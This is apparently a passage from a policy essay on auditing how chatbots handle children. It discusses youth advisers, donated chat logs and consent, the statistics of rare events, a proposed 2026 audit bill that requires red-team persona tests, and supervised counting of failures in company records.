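Young people are easiest to involve as paid advisers. They can correct how a persona talks about homework or friendship, and clinicians can then write the parts of the conversation that involve a crisis. Researchers should pay the young people fairly, but not so much that they feel unable to quit. A panel that meets in an office after school will tend to attract confident teenagers with supportive parents. These teenagers may know little about how an isolated 13-year-old writes at night.

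Donated conversations are better evidence, but consent is harder to obtain. Researchers normally need a parent's permission, and a teenager whose chats are about that parent, or about a relationship the parent doesn't know about, probably won't ask for it. A donor may also have written about a friend's self-harm or abuse, and the friend hasn't consented to sharing it. Researchers can let donors delete messages before sharing the rest, but donors may delete the most useful ones.

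Donations are also too few to measure rare events. The largest set of young people's logs described so far contains 344. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a given dangerous situation, a random sample of that size has only a 29% chance of containing an example (1 − 0.999³⁴⁴). An auditor with a million company records could expect to find about 1,000 examples.

The US Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a bill that two senators introduced in June, would require every chatbot provider to pay for an independent audit each year. Auditors could not have received money from any chatbot provider in the previous three years, which would apparently exclude Common Sense Media if OpenAI has funded it in that time. Auditors would red-team the product through controlled test accounts, so the bill would legally require persona tests that now breach the terms of service.

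The bill bars test accounts from using any real communication from a child. This protects children's privacy, but it also seems to forbid auditors from building realistic personas from donated messages, even when the donors agreed, so auditors would have to keep guessing how children write. An exception for messages donated with consent would fix this at little risk.

Regulators could also give approved researchers access to anonymised, combined audit data if they promised not to identify any provider. Researchers who found that one chatbot fails far more often than the others would therefore be unable to tell parents which one. The full audit reports would be confidential, and only summaries would be made public. The bill is less restrictive about involving children in low-risk work. It would require companies to test with representative groups of children and parents whether people can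 find and understand the safety settings.

A company could provide much of the missing information without letting outsiders read children's chats, by answering questions as the police did for Chiang and Grant. Auditors would write software that sorts conversations by situation and marks the chatbot's failures, and test it on donated conversations. The company would then run it on its own records under supervision and release only the counts. The software would make mistakes, especially with hints and slang, and someone would have to verify that the company had run it on all the records. But auditors would learn how often children get into each situation.
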